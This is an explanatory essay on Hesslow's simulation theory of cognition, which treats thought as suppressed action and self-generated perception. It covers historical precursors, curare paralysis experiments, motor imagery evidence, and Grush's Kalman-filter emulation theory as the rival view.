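# Hesslow's simulation hypothesis: can perception continue without sensory input?

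## The question and the background it needs

When someone switches off the radio halfway through a song, the tune often continues in their head. They still experience something like hearing, with the notes in order and sometimes in the singer's voice. People can also picture the way home or imagine the feel of a cold handrail. Psychologists call this mental imagery, which means seeing, hearing or feeling something "in the mind" without a matching stimulus.

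Such cases raise the question of whether the processing that makes up perception can run without sensory input, or whether the tune in the head comes from some other process that merely reminds us of hearing. Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University in Sweden, thinks that perception can run on its own. Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, describes thinking, or at least some very important kinds of it, as simulated interaction with the environment. On his account, the brain prepares actions that it does not carry out, and these set off activity in its sensory areas like that of real perception. If Hesslow is right, hearing a tune in the head, planning a journey and arguing silently with a colleague all involve this kind of simulation. Rival accounts attribute these abilities to a separate internal model of the world, or deny that thinking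 has much to do with perception.

### From the senses to the muscles, and back

Hearing a song begins in the inner ear, where cells turn vibrations into nerve signals. The signals pass through several relay stations to the auditory cortex, part of the brain's folded outer layer. Similarly, visual signals travel from the retina through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. "Sensory cortex" refers to all the cortical areas that process sight, sound, touch and the other senses.

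Activity spreads forward from sensory cortex to the frontal lobes, which organise action. Hesslow describes them as a hierarchy, using the example of making a sandwich. The prefrontal cortex, at the very front, deals with the general goal. Premotor areas behind it put together the steps, such as slicing the bread, with help from the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, two structures outside the cortex. Finally, the primary motor cortex sends signals towards particular muscles. When the muscles contract, the knife moves, the bread looks and feels different, and the eyes and fingers send new signals to the brain. Ordinarily, then, the loop from perception to action and back passes through the outside world.

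Hesslow points to an extensive set of fibres that run from the frontal lobe back to all parts of sensory cortex. Frontal activity may be able to act on the auditory cortex, for example, directly through these fibres, bypassing muscles, air and ears. The anatomy proves only that the path exists. Hesslow concedes that nobody understands its functions well, and fibres of this kind might dampen sensory activity just as easily as start it.

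### What the instruments can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common form of brain imaging, tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It can show that auditory cortex becomes more active while someone imagines a song. But each measurement pools a very large number of cells over a second or more, so we cannot tell from the scan whether those cells are doing what they do when someone hears a song.

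Decoding extracts more information from the same data. Researchers train a statistical classifier to tell from brain activity which of several things a person is looking at, then test it on activity recorded while the person only imagines them. If the classifier still identifies them well, seeing and imagining share some pattern of activity. How much they share, and whether the brain uses it, remains open.

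Fine electrodes can record the firing of single neurons, which is the most direct measurement available. In humans, though, surgeons implant them only for medical reasons, so few patients have them, and they are seldom placed where a psychologist would choose. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records from electrodes on the scalp, is far easier to use and tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. *Brain computer interfaces in neurological rehabilitation* lists its weaknesses as poor spatial detail, a limited range of frequencies, and contamination by electrical signals from the eyes and the muscles of the head.

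These recordings cannot show whether thought depends on the activity they pick up. To test this, researchers study people with brain damage, or disturb a brain area and see what the person can no longer do.

### Other ideas called simulation

The word "simulation" causes much confusion. In *What we mean when we say semantic*, Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024) brought together 52 scholars to define 17 contested terms in the study of meaning, including "simulation".

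Hesslow's simulation hypothesis is a claim about what brains do. It takes the physical world for granted and is unrelated to the idea that we live in a computer simulation, which is what "the simulation hypothesis" usually means outside neuroscience.

In philosophy of mind and psychology, "simulation theory" usually means the view that we understand other people by simulating their situation. On this view, we work out what a friend will do after missing a train by imagining that we missed it ourselves. Hesslow cites Robert Gordon's 1986 paper for this view and calls it a different idea from his own, but he expects the mechanism in his theory to operate when we understand other minds. Someone can still accept Hesslow's theory without accepting the other. They might agree with him about how a person plans to get a sofa up a staircase, but think that we predict what our friends will do by applying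 general rules about how people behave.

For Hesslow, a simulated action is one that the brain prepares in its motor areas but stops before the body moves. Simulated perception is activity in sensory cortex that resembles the activity during actual perception but starts within the brain. Neither requires deliberate pretending.

### From Hume to the muscle theory

Hesslow traces the basic idea to philosophers of the 18th and 19th centuries and does not claim much originality for it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are what we sense and feel, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions. On this view, thinking of a tune differs from hearing it mainly in strength. Hume also held that one idea leads to another by association, as when smoke makes us think of fire.

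In 1890 William James wrote that, according to the "commonly received idea", imagination is "only a milder degree of the same process" as perceiving the thing imagined. Hesslow notes that this view had no real experimental support at the time.

Hume's copies and James's milder process concern the sensory side of Hesslow's hypothesis, and the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain supplied ideas about the action side. In *The Senses and the Intellect*, Bain called thinking "restrained speaking or acting". On this view, someone who thinks of a sharp reply has begun to say it and held back. Bain also wrote at length about how we learn to associate our actions with the effects we then perceive. If that association works even when we hold an action back, starting an action can bring its usual result to mind, which is most of what Hesslow's hypothesis needs. Kotchoubey (2018) offers a newer version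 of the idea in *Human Consciousness*, treating consciousness as a kind of behaviour in which a creature runs through its options in advance instead of acting them out.

Bain's phrase leaves it unclear where the restraint happens. The brain might stop an action before sending any command to the muscles, or it might send the command and the muscles might contract too weakly for anyone to notice. Many psychologists of the early 20th century favoured the second view. According to *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, a "motor theory of thought" dominated experimental psychology around 1900 and reached its peak with Margaret Washburn's book *Movement and Mental Imagery*, which traced all thought to movements, some of them extremely small. The behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only what an observer could measure, had reason to favour this theory, because an instrument might detect a twitch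 of the tongue but could not detect an idea. For John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thinking was speech in which the movements had become too small to make a sound.

The muscle theory was plausible, because faint electrical activity appears in the muscles of the face and throat when people talk silently to themselves. *Inner speech and the body error theory* describes a wearable device, AlterEgo, that reads this activity through the skin and identifies the intended words with 92% accuracy. Muscle activity accompanies other kinds of thinking too. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) reports that electrical activity at the scalp, much of it from muscle, rose when 98 people did mental tasks. The rise did not depend on how hard a task was, but it was larger when the task involved moving the eyes or limbs.

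These findings show that muscles are active while people think, but the activity may only accompany thought, as drumming one's fingers can during an exam. The obvious test is to paralyse the muscles and see whether thought stops.

### The curare experiment

Curare, a plant poison, makes the test possible. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing the chemical acetylcholine, which acts on receptors on the muscle's surface. Curare blocks these receptors, so the muscle does not respond even though the brain can still send commands along the nerve.

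The people who ran the test were more concerned about surgical patients than about the theory of thought. Anaesthetists had started to give curare during surgery, and some believed that it made patients unconscious as well as paralysed. A few therefore used it with only a local anaesthetic, or with none. The anaesthetist Scott Smith suspected that such patients were awake, and had colleagues paralyse him to find out.

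The Curious Clinicians' podcast episode *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* (2022) gives a timeline of the case. The infusion of d-tubocurarine, a purified extract of curare, began at 2:11 pm on 10 January 1946. By 2:20 Smith could not speak, though he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he could no longer open his eyes, but he could still feel pain and signal correct answers to questions. Over the next twenty minutes or so he lost all voluntary movement. His colleagues put a breathing tube in at 2:45 and gave the first dose of the antidote at 2:51.

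Smith had been awake the whole time. Thirty years later he remembered the minutes before the tube went in, when he felt that he was drowning and "would give anything to be able to take one deep breath". He had this fairly elaborate thought while he could not move. Smith and three colleagues published the result in 1947 as "The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine", and psychologists have cited it ever since as the refutation of Watson.

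*Inner speech and the body error theory* argues that others have read too much into Smith's curare experiment. Smith's colleagues recorded his brain and heart but not his speech muscles, so nobody knows whether those muscles were completely inactive. The psychologist F. J. McGuigan had pointed out that animals supposedly paralysed with curare sometimes still show muscle signals of up to about 20 microvolts. Nobody asked Smith to talk to himself either, so the experiment cannot show that inner speech survived.

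Both objections are fair, but the one about inner speech does little to help Watson, whose theory required all thought to be movement. The one about silent muscles is more serious, but later experiments largely answer it. Halder, Juel and colleagues, in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, analysed recordings from six volunteers who lay awake under cisatracurium, a modern drug that blocks the same receptors. This time the experimenters confirmed the paralysis by recording from muscle, and the volunteers did mental tasks while paralysed. For part of the session, a tight cuff kept the drug out of one forearm so that they could signal. This small exception to the paralysis hardly helps a theory about the tongue and throat. The 2008 study of scalp recordings also included four paralysed people, whose recordings during mental tasks were free of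 muscle signals.

Halder and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on the EEG that Smith's team used to check that he was awake. They trained a classifier to tell normal wakefulness from sedation, then gave it recordings from the awake but paralysed volunteers. Using one popular measure of signal complexity, it labelled every five-second stretch as unaware, apparently because the measure had been responding to muscle activity. Using power in the alpha band, a slower brain rhythm, it was right 93% of the time, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six people. Volunteers' signals at the time and their later memories are still better evidence than EEG that they were thinking.

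The memories of anaesthetists who volunteered to be paralysed while awake do not suggest that their minds had lost their main working part. *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) reports that anxiety was common and that one volunteer expected to die. But paralysis with rocuronium felt "indistinguishable from lying comfortably at rest", according to the paper, as quoted in the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*.

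So the muscle version of Bain's idea fails, at least as a claim about what thought consists of from moment to moment. Thought might still need the body's feedback over the long run, which forty minutes of curare is too short to test. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* suggests that people in the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may produce fewer ideas because nothing they intend has any effect.

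Paralysis by curare does not count against the version confined to the brain, because curare acts only at the last step, where nerve meets muscle. The goal, the plan and even the final command can still occur as usual, and there is direct evidence that some of this does happen. *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* describes an experiment in which Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves with a similar drug, stayed fully conscious and tried to move their limbs. They felt strong effort, "as if trying to move an object of immense weight", and to their surprise they also felt movement. When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt them straighten slightly, so the illusion was not simply a preview of the action's normal result.

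However, Smith's experience with curare doesn't settle whether the tune can continue after the radio goes quiet, because curare paralyzed his muscles but left his senses working. He could still hear his colleagues talking and feel it when they hurt him, whereas the listener no longer receives the sound of the radio.

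## Hesslow's account: thought as unfinished action and self-generated perception

When a song on the radio stops, the ears stop sending it to the auditory cortex. If the tune continues in the mind as a kind of hearing, some other part of the brain must be keeping the auditory cortex active. Hesslow thinks the frontal lobes can do this by preparing an action, such as humming the next line, without carrying it out. He developed the idea in papers from 1994 and 2002, and the 2012 version rests on the same three assumptions as the 2002 version.

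### Three assumptions

The first assumption is that the early stages of an action in the frontal lobes can run without the last ones. Hesslow therefore describes a simulated action as "a suppressed or unfinished action". In the lecture slides *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, Hesslow (2012) compares this to a car whose engine is running but not connected to the wheels.

The second assumption is that other parts of the brain can set off simulated perception in sensory cortex. Bain had already written that when a feeling comes back to mind, it occupies "the very same parts" of the brain as it did the first time. Hesslow similarly calls imagining and remembering essentially the same kind of process as perceiving. For him, imagining a ball is like seeing one because the brain activity can lead to the same range of responses, such as naming the ball, pointing at it, reaching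 for it or drawing it. He does not mean that the brain makes a picture and then looks at it.

The third assumption, anticipation, connects the other two. It builds on the association Bain described between actions and their effects. Hesslow argues that once the brain has learned such an association, preparing the action is enough to set off activity like that of perceiving its usual result. One perception can also set off another, as when the smell of coffee brings its taste to mind. But Hesslow is more interested in actions, because an animal that could anticipate their results could find out where its behaviour would lead before acting. Without anticipation, someone might start to reach for a cup and also picture a cup, but neither would lead to the other.

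### How one step leads to the next

Hesslow uses capital letters for what happens outside the brain and lowercase letters for what happens inside it. S is a situation, and s is the activity it causes in the sensory cortex. R is an observable response, and r is its preparation in the frontal lobes.

Suppose someone is standing in front of a closed fridge (S₁). The sight of the door causes activity in their visual cortex (s₁), which leads them to prepare to pull the handle (r₁). They pull it (R₁), and now they are in front of an open fridge (S₂). The sight of the shelves causes new activity (s₂), they prepare to reach for the milk (r₂), and so on:

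S₁ → s₁ → r₁ → R₁ → S₂ → s₂ → r₂ → R₂ → …

At this stage the only route from r₁ to s₂ goes through the arm, the door and the eyes. But in front of this fridge, r₁ is nearly always followed by s₂, and the brain can learn to link them directly. The link depends on the situation as well as the action, since the same pull on a cupboard door leads to the sight of plates. From then on, a shorter chain can run inside the brain:

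s₁ → r₁ → s₂ → r₂ → s₃ → …

The person gets something like the sight of the shelves even though the fridge door stays shut. It is based on what they usually see when they open the fridge, which may not match what is in there today. Hesslow sees no limit in principle to the length of such a chain of simulated actions and perceptions, which can continue until something in the outside world interrupts it.

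A related idea in neuroscience is the efference copy, a copy of a motor command that goes to other parts of the brain, including sensory areas. Hesslow insists that every stage of preparing an action can set off simulated perception, not just the final command. This includes the early stage, when the brain has settled only on a general goal. He can imagine "going to Paris" in a single step and see the Eiffel Tower without first imagining packing or queuing at the airport.

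He also thinks we can combine familiar experiences in new ways. Hesslow has never flown an aeroplane, but he has pulled levers, sat in front of instrument panels and looked out of aeroplane windows, and he can put these together to imagine flying one.

### The rats that avoided the dark box

Hesslow's main example is an experiment that the psychologists Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman published in 1949. They let rats explore a T-shaped maze. The left arm led to a dark box and the right arm to a light one, and both boxes contained food. Then they moved the rats to a dark chamber similar to the left-hand box and gave them electric shocks through the feet. When the rats returned to the maze, they went straight to the light box.

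This was hard to explain if animals simply repeat rewarded actions and avoid punished ones. Turning left had brought food as often as turning right, and no rat had ever received a shock for turning left.

Tolman's explanation was that animals form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. On this reading, the rat knows that the left arm leads to a dark box, has since learned that dark boxes are dangerous, and infers that it should go right. Hesslow thinks that the three assumptions can explain the same behaviour without a map or an inference:

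1. At the junction, the rat sees the two arms (s₁) and sometimes begins to prepare a left turn (r₁).
2. While exploring, it learned that a left turn leads to the dark box, so the preparation sets off activity like that of seeing the box (s₂).
3. Because of the shocks, the sight of a dark box now causes fear. The simulated sight causes fear too.
4. The fear suppresses the left turn before the rat has made it.
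5. Preparing a right turn sets off nothing frightening, so the rat goes right.

Hesslow says that the rat "anticipates" the dark box in a fairly concrete sense, because the anticipation is an event in its sensory cortex.

The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict that the rat will turn right. Hesslow's has the advantage of using only processes we already have reason to believe in, such as learned fear. But Tolman and Gleitman did not record from the rats' brains, so nobody knows whether these rats prepared a left turn, or whether anything like the sight of a dark box followed.

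Hesslow therefore looks for cases in which a map and a set of learned links would lead to different behaviour. Someone with a map who knows the way from the station to the hospital also knows the way back, but learned links run only from an action to its result. Hesslow cites evidence that people often learn a route in one direction and cannot follow it in the other. He also cites Moeser's study of student nurses who worked in a complicated hospital building. After two years they still had no overall mental map of it, but found their way around quite well.

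A set of links can also serve some of the purposes of a map. If I have walked from home to the bakery one day and from the bakery to the station another, I can combine the two walks and predict that I will end up at the station. The links don't obviously provide a shortcut across a park where I have never been, which a map would show. Hesslow accepts that people may sometimes use real maps, and argues only that a simpler mechanism can often achieve the same result.

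### Puzzles, silent speech and holding something in mind

The same chain can explain how people solve the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to study planning. It has three pockets, with room for one, two and three balls. The solver moves one ball at a time to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. On Hesslow's account, when someone solves it in their head, preparing to move a ball produces brain activity like that of seeing the new arrangement, and they respond to this with the next move. If they reach a dead end, they can look at the real balls and start again. A blindfolded chess player can't look back at the board, so a full explanation of planning must also cover how people hold a position in mind.

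When someone asks us a question, the sound activates the auditory cortex and then Wernicke's area, which helps us understand speech. Broca's area in the frontal lobe prepares a reply, and the motor cortex sends it to the tongue and lips. We then hear our own words and can respond to them, perhaps with a correction. Hesslow suggests that preparing the words can activate the auditory areas directly, which would allow the whole exchange to happen silently when we talk to ourselves. There is good evidence that silent speech involves the motor system. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found signs of it in the motor cortex while working on brain implants that help people with paralysis communicate. Whether preparing the words makes us "hear" them is a separate question.

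Working memory holds information for a short time. In a typical test, a monkey watches someone put food in one of two wells and cover both with identical cards. A screen comes down for several seconds, and then the monkey may choose a well. Many psychologists think that the monkey keeps the information in a specialised temporary store in the prefrontal cortex. Hesslow thinks that no such store is necessary. We can hold a cup of coffee for minutes, and he sees no reason why a simulated action should not last as well. In his account, while the monkey prepares to lift the right card, the preparation sustains activity in its visual cortex like that of seeing the food. Working memory should then involve both frontal and sensory areas, as a growing number of studies had found by 2012.

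This works well if the monkey knows what it will have to do. But if I have to remember a face without knowing whether I will need to describe it or pick it out of a line-up, it is not obvious which action I am preparing. Hesslow could answer that I am preparing an abstract action, such as looking at the face, just as "going to Paris" is abstract. But the more abstract the action, the harder it is to check whether the brain is preparing it.

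Hesslow treats long-term memory in a similar way. We recall what a place looks like by simulating a visit, so remembering a place and imagining one should involve much the same brain activity. He points out that people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, are also much worse at imagining new experiences.

### Doing without an inner agent, representations or new circuits

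In Hesslow's account, the simulation runs without anyone directing it. In the maze, the sight of the junction starts the process, learned links continue it, and fear stops the left turn. Hesslow complains that theories based on internal models and stored information are "homunculus theories in a new guise". A homunculus is a little person inside the head who looks at the pictures and makes the decisions. Such a theory explains very little, because it leaves unexplained how the little person thinks.

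For similar reasons, Hesslow avoids talking about representations, the internal stand-ins for things in the world that most theories of thinking rely on. He does not quite deny that they exist, and he accepts that his learned links could amount to an internal model if that means only a pattern of connection strengths between neurons that happens to give the right results. But he thinks the term "representation" explains less than it seems to, like the "dormitive virtue" in Molière's play, where a would-be doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

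Hesslow also tries to explain thinking without any brain circuits that evolved specially for it. All mammals have a motor cortex, sensory cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia. These vary in size and to some extent in their fine wiring, but he sees no radically new kind of circuit in humans. Thinking must then depend on circuits that evolved to help animals move around and find food, shelter and mates. Hesslow attributes the fact that humans can plan a holiday and cows cannot to differences of degree in things like the speed, precision and capacity of learning, though he does not show that these differences are large enough to explain it.

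His account would explain why the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, which are well known for their role in movement, also become active when people sit still and think. Hesslow cites studies that found activity in the cerebellum while people imagined movements, worked on the Tower of London puzzle, or did mental rotation, judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Part of the basal ganglia is also active during the Tower of London, and people with Parkinson's disease, which reduces the basal ganglia's supply of dopamine, do the puzzle worse or differently. If planning a move in a puzzle means preparing a movement, we should expect the brain to use the structures that help with movement.

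Hesslow also cites experiments by Ronald Finke. When people point at a target while wearing prisms that shift their view sideways, they miss at first and then adapt. Finke found that people adapted even if they only imagined missing. This kind of adaptation seems to depend on the cerebellum, so Hesslow takes the result to mean that a simulated error can train the cerebellum in the same way as a real one. But the cerebellum might instead play a part in thinking because it does some more general job, of which helping with movement is only one example.

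### Evidence that people prepare the movements they imagine

Hesslow considers the evidence for simulated action and simulated perception strong. He admits that there is "not much direct evidence" for anticipation, but thinks there is plenty of indirect evidence.

The evidence for simulated action comes mainly from studies of motor imagery, in which people imagine making a movement while keeping still. In *The timing of mentally represented actions* (1989), Decety, Jeannerod and Prablanc asked people with good visual imagery to look at a target 5, 10 or 15 metres away, then either walk to it without being able to see or imagine walking to it. The imagined walks took almost the same time as the real ones, as we would expect if imagining a walk uses the brain processes that control walking.

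In a second experiment, the same people carried a 25-kilogram weight on their shoulders. Their real walks took no longer than before, but their imagined walks took about 30% longer. If the imagined walk were just the real one without the leg movements, the two times should still have matched. Perhaps the volunteers prepared a more forceful walk and mistook the extra effort for extra time. Or they may have assumed that a heavy load would slow them down and imagined a slower walk. If so, they might also have based their imagined walks in the first experiment on what they knew about walking. Hesslow himself says such experiments provide suggestive evidence at best.

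Changes in the body are harder to explain that way. When people imagine running on a treadmill, their heart rate and breathing go up with the speed they imagine, and most people cannot raise their heart rate just by deciding to.

Brain measurements provide more direct evidence. In one of the earliest studies, *Distribution of cerebral blood flow in the dominant hemisphere during motor ideation* (1977), Ingvar and Philipson measured blood flow in the left half of the brain in six patients, four of them neurologically normal. They took measurements while the patients rested, imagined clenching the right hand rhythmically, and actually moved it. According to Hesslow, activity increased towards the front of the frontal lobes in both tasks, but only real movement activated the primary motor cortex. The first assumption predicts this pattern. Six patients are very few, but later studies with better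 scanners have also found activity in premotor areas during imagined movement.

These later studies have been less clear about the primary motor cortex. Hesslow cites one that found activity there during imagery at about 30% of its level during real movement. Magnetic stimulation seems to support this finding. Researchers hold a coil over the motor cortex and send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, which can make a muscle twitch. In 1999, Luciano Fadiga and colleagues found that when people imagined bending and straightening the right arm, a weaker pulse than usual was enough to excite the pathway to the muscles that the movement would use. According to *Constraints on hand-foot coordination associated with phase dependent modulation of corticospinal excitability*, imagining a rhythmic foot movement makes the pathway to the forearm more and less excitable in time with that movement,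 in a way that favours moving hand and foot in the same direction.

Perhaps the most striking evidence comes from a patient John Schwoebel and colleagues described in 2002, who had damage to both parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. When they asked the patient only to imagine a hand movement, the hand moved, and the patient did not notice. Hesslow takes this to show that an imagined movement is a real one that the brain normally suppresses. That is a natural interpretation, but it rests on one patient with damage to an area that people need for accurate motor imagery, so the patient might have made the movement instead of imagining it.

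Some of this evidence shows activity further along the motor pathway than Hesslow's definition allows. In 2012 he described a simulated action as an action that the brain interrupts before it activates the primary motor cortex, yet he also took the magnetic stimulation results to show weak activity in the motor cortex's final output. In an opinion letter, Lebon and Neige argue that imagining a movement changes activity beyond the cells that carry signals out of the motor cortex. It would be safer for Hesslow to say only that the action stops before the muscles contract.

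### How imagined and real movements differ

The French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who co-wrote the walking study, had his own "motor simulation theory", which holds that an imagined action is a real action in every respect except that the person does not carry it out. Unlike Hesslow, he relied on mental representations of actions, but the two theories share most of their evidence. O'Shea and Moran reviewed this evidence in *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?* (2017) and concluded that Jeannerod's theory is too vague about what simulation involves.

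They agree that imagined and real movements activate many of the same regions, but point to consistent differences within these regions. In the supplementary motor area, which helps to organise sequences of movements, imagining mainly activates the front part and moving mainly activates the part behind it. Imagining also tends to produce more activity than moving in parts of the prefrontal cortex. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that imagining is an unfinished action, because an unfinished action should involve only part of what the finished one does. Some of the extra activity may come from the effort of holding the movement back, which Hesslow's account requires, but O'Shea and Moran note that nobody has worked out when or how the brain does this.

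They also show that the match in timing is less reliable than the first walking experiment suggests. It often fails for complex movements, two-handed movements, and movements with an added weight. Experts' imagined times generally match their real times better than novices' do. The match is also closer when people are alert than when they are relaxed, and it is worst early and late in the day.

Some researchers have proposed a "motor-cognitive model" to account for these differences. According to *Executive functions in motor imagery*, imagining a movement and performing it involve the same planning but differ once the movement is under way. On this model, a person performing the movement can rely on feedback from the body, while a person imagining it has to keep it going with general mental resources such as working memory. When people do mental arithmetic at the same time, their imagined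 movements take longer but their real movements do not. Disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses has the same effect.

Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues (2026) tested this model in *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* by combining the results of 697 brain imaging studies. Working memory tasks activated 60% of the brain volume that motor imagery activated, while real movement activated 28% of it. Much of this gap arose because the working memory network is more than twice as large as the movement network. When the researchers shrank the networks to the same size, the overlap with motor imagery was 36% for working memory and 32% for movement.

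This difference may not be a problem for Hesslow, because he thinks working memory consists of simulated actions. If he is right, we should expect imagined movement and working memory to overlap. The low overlap between imagined and real movement is more of a problem, since most of the volume that imagery activates lies outside the network for movement. In the outer part of the prefrontal cortex, imagery shared 92% of its volume with working memory and none with real movement. Hesslow could reply that simple movements need little planning, and that people who make them in a scanner may hardly use the higher levels of the frontal hierarchy. To test this, researchers would need to compare imagined and real versions of actions that are hard to plan.

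Imai, Shinozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery*, note that only 18% of 122 earlier studies detected activity in the primary motor cortex during imagery. They suspected that many people had pictured the movement instead of imagining how it felt. So they asked ten men first to tap with one of four fingers and then to imagine the feeling of doing so, and recorded from the muscles to rule out small movements. They trained a classifier on one task and tested whether it could identify the finger in the other. It was right 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 37.5% of the time when they repeated the study with 14 people. Imagining a tap therefore has something in common with making one, but scores this close to chance don't show that they are the same. Imai and colleagues call the two "partially similar, but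 not equivalent". *FRIST* (2026), a paper on reading finger movements from EEG, also reports brain scans in which imagining a finger movement mainly activated planning areas, and activated the primary motor and touch areas less than real movement did.

Electrodes inside the motor cortex give a better idea of what the difference might be. Van Caenegem and colleagues describe a study by Brian Dekleva and colleagues, who recorded from many neurons while people made or imagined wrist movements. The activity had three independent components. One occurred in both tasks, one only during real movement, and one only during imagery. The imagery-only component changed over time much like activity during a real movement, but in a combination of neurons that has no effect on the muscles.

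This result fits Hesslow's comparison with an engine that is running but not connected to the wheels. It fits less well with Bain's claim that an imagined action is the real one in a weaker form, because the motor cortex seems to run a similar process in a different pattern of cells. The result is consistent with Hesslow's first assumption, which requires only that the activity resemble that of a normal action, but not with Jeannerod's claim that imagined and real actions are the same except for the final step.

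O'Shea and Moran argue that if each simulated action sets off a perception, and each perception sets off another action, as in Hesslow's version, it is unclear how the process stops. An imagined reach can't end as a real one does, with the hand touching the cup. Hesslow says that an external stimulus can end the chain, but people can also imagine pouring a single cup of tea and then move on to another thought without any outside interruption. O'Shea and Moran suggest that emulation theory, in which the brain also simulates feedback from the body, might explain this better, because the brain could compare the simulated feedback with the goal and stop when they match.

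## The rival view that the brain runs an internal model

If the brain ends an imagined reach by comparing simulated feedback with the goal, something has to produce that feedback. Rick Grush, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the brain has circuits that imitate the body and its surroundings. In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) calls these circuits emulators, his name for forward models, which predict the next sensory state from the current state and a motor command. When we move, the emulator uses a copy of the command to predict what we will see and feel, and sensory input then corrects the prediction. When we imagine moving, the command never reaches the muscles, the brain ignores sensory input, and the emulator runs alone.

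Hesslow lists Grush among the modern authors with ideas similar to his own, and both agree that imagining an action involves the brain's motor areas. But Grush thinks activity there is not enough. He compares imagination to a pilot in a flight simulator, which turns the pilot's movements into instrument readings and a view from the window. A pilot making the same movements in an empty room would get no readings.

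### Combining a prediction with what the senses report

*Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* gives one reason why a brain might need a forward model. According to the paper, correcting a movement using vision takes about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and by then a fast-moving hand is somewhere else. A prediction based on the motor command can be ready sooner. Because predictions can be wrong, it makes sense to combine them with sensory information and rely more on whichever is more reliable at the time.

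Engineers do this with a procedure called the Kalman filter. Grush explains it with the example of a ship's navigators, who start from the last position on the chart and use the engine speed and rudder angle to work out where the ship should be now. Then they take bearings on landmarks. If the bearings give a different position, they move their mark part of the way towards it. They move it further if the currents are unpredictable, and less far if the bearings are poor.

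In one dimension, the calculation is:

prediction = old estimate + effect of the command

K = predicted variance / (predicted variance + sensor variance)

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed value − prediction)

Variance measures uncertainty. Its square root is the typical error, so a variance of 0.04 square metres means a typical error of about 20 centimetres. The Kalman gain, K, ranges from 0, where sensory input has no effect, to 1, where it completely replaces the prediction.

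Suppose someone is walking away from a door down a dim corridor and estimates that they are 2.0 m from it, with a variance of 0.03. They take a step of 0.5 m. Steps vary a little in length, which adds 0.01 to the variance, so the prediction is 2.5 m with a variance of 0.04. They judge the distance by sight to be 2.7 m, but in the dim light this visual estimate has a variance of 0.06. K is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.4, and the new estimate is 2.5 + 0.4 × (2.7 − 2.5) = 2.58 m. Its variance is (1 − 0.4) × 0.04 = 0.024, so it is more reliable than either the prediction or the visual estimate alone.

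Now they shut their eyes and take two more steps. For simplicity, suppose no other sense helps, so K is 0. The estimate moves to 3.08 m and then 3.58 m, while its variance grows to 0.034 and then 0.044. They still have a specific estimate of their position, but it is becoming less reliable. If they open their eyes after one more step, K will be about 0.47, so they should give that first glimpse more weight than they gave their eyes before.

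Grush thinks imagery works like the steps with closed eyes, except that the legs stay still too. The brain sends the commands for two steps only to the emulator, and the person imagines the view from further down the corridor. Grush doesn't claim that the brain calculates perfectly, and he points out that real navigators are often good but seldom optimal.

### Evidence that people predict their own movements

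In *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) tested whether people combine prediction and sensation in this way. Eight men made 300 arm movements each. Before every movement they saw their arm for two seconds, and then the light went out. They slid one thumb along a line until they heard a tone, then used the other hand to move a cursor to where they thought the thumb was.

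The men overestimated how far they had moved. This error grew for about a second, peaked at 0.9 cm, and then gradually shrank. If they had relied only on their motor commands, the error should have kept growing. Sensation from the arm alone could not explain the pattern either. A Kalman filter reproduced it well. The men had just seen their arm at the start, so the filter relied mostly on the prediction at first. It gave more weight to sensation as the prediction became less accurate.

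Wolpert and colleagues could reproduce the overestimate only by assuming that the forward model exaggerates the effect of force on the arm. In another paper on the same experiment, *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, they defend this assumption by noting that people tend to reach too short when they point. The assumption also helped to explain why the men overestimated more when a motor pushed the hand along and less when it resisted the hand.

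Other experiments suggest that people can keep predicting when the input stops. Grush cites a study by Mehta and Schaal in which people balanced a pole while the experimenters briefly blocked their view, and performed as if they were using something like a Kalman filter. Springer, Parkinson and Prinz (2013), in *Action simulation*, describe experiments by Graf and colleagues on predicting what other people will do. Volunteers watched moving dots that marked the joints of a person performing an action such as a basketball shot. The figure disappeared for up to 700 milliseconds, then reappeared in a still pose, and the volunteers judged whether it had turned to one side. They made fewer mistakes when the pose matched the point the hidden movement would have reached by then. The advantage vanished when the figures were upside down, so the volunteers seem to have used their knowledge of how people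 normally move.

There is also evidence that the brain treats its predictions differently from its goals. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* describes an experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer, who rotated a cursor's movement so that it no longer followed the hand. They told people to aim at a neighbouring target so that the cursor would hit the correct one. People's movements adapted to the gap between where they aimed and where the cursor went, not to whether the cursor hit the correct target.

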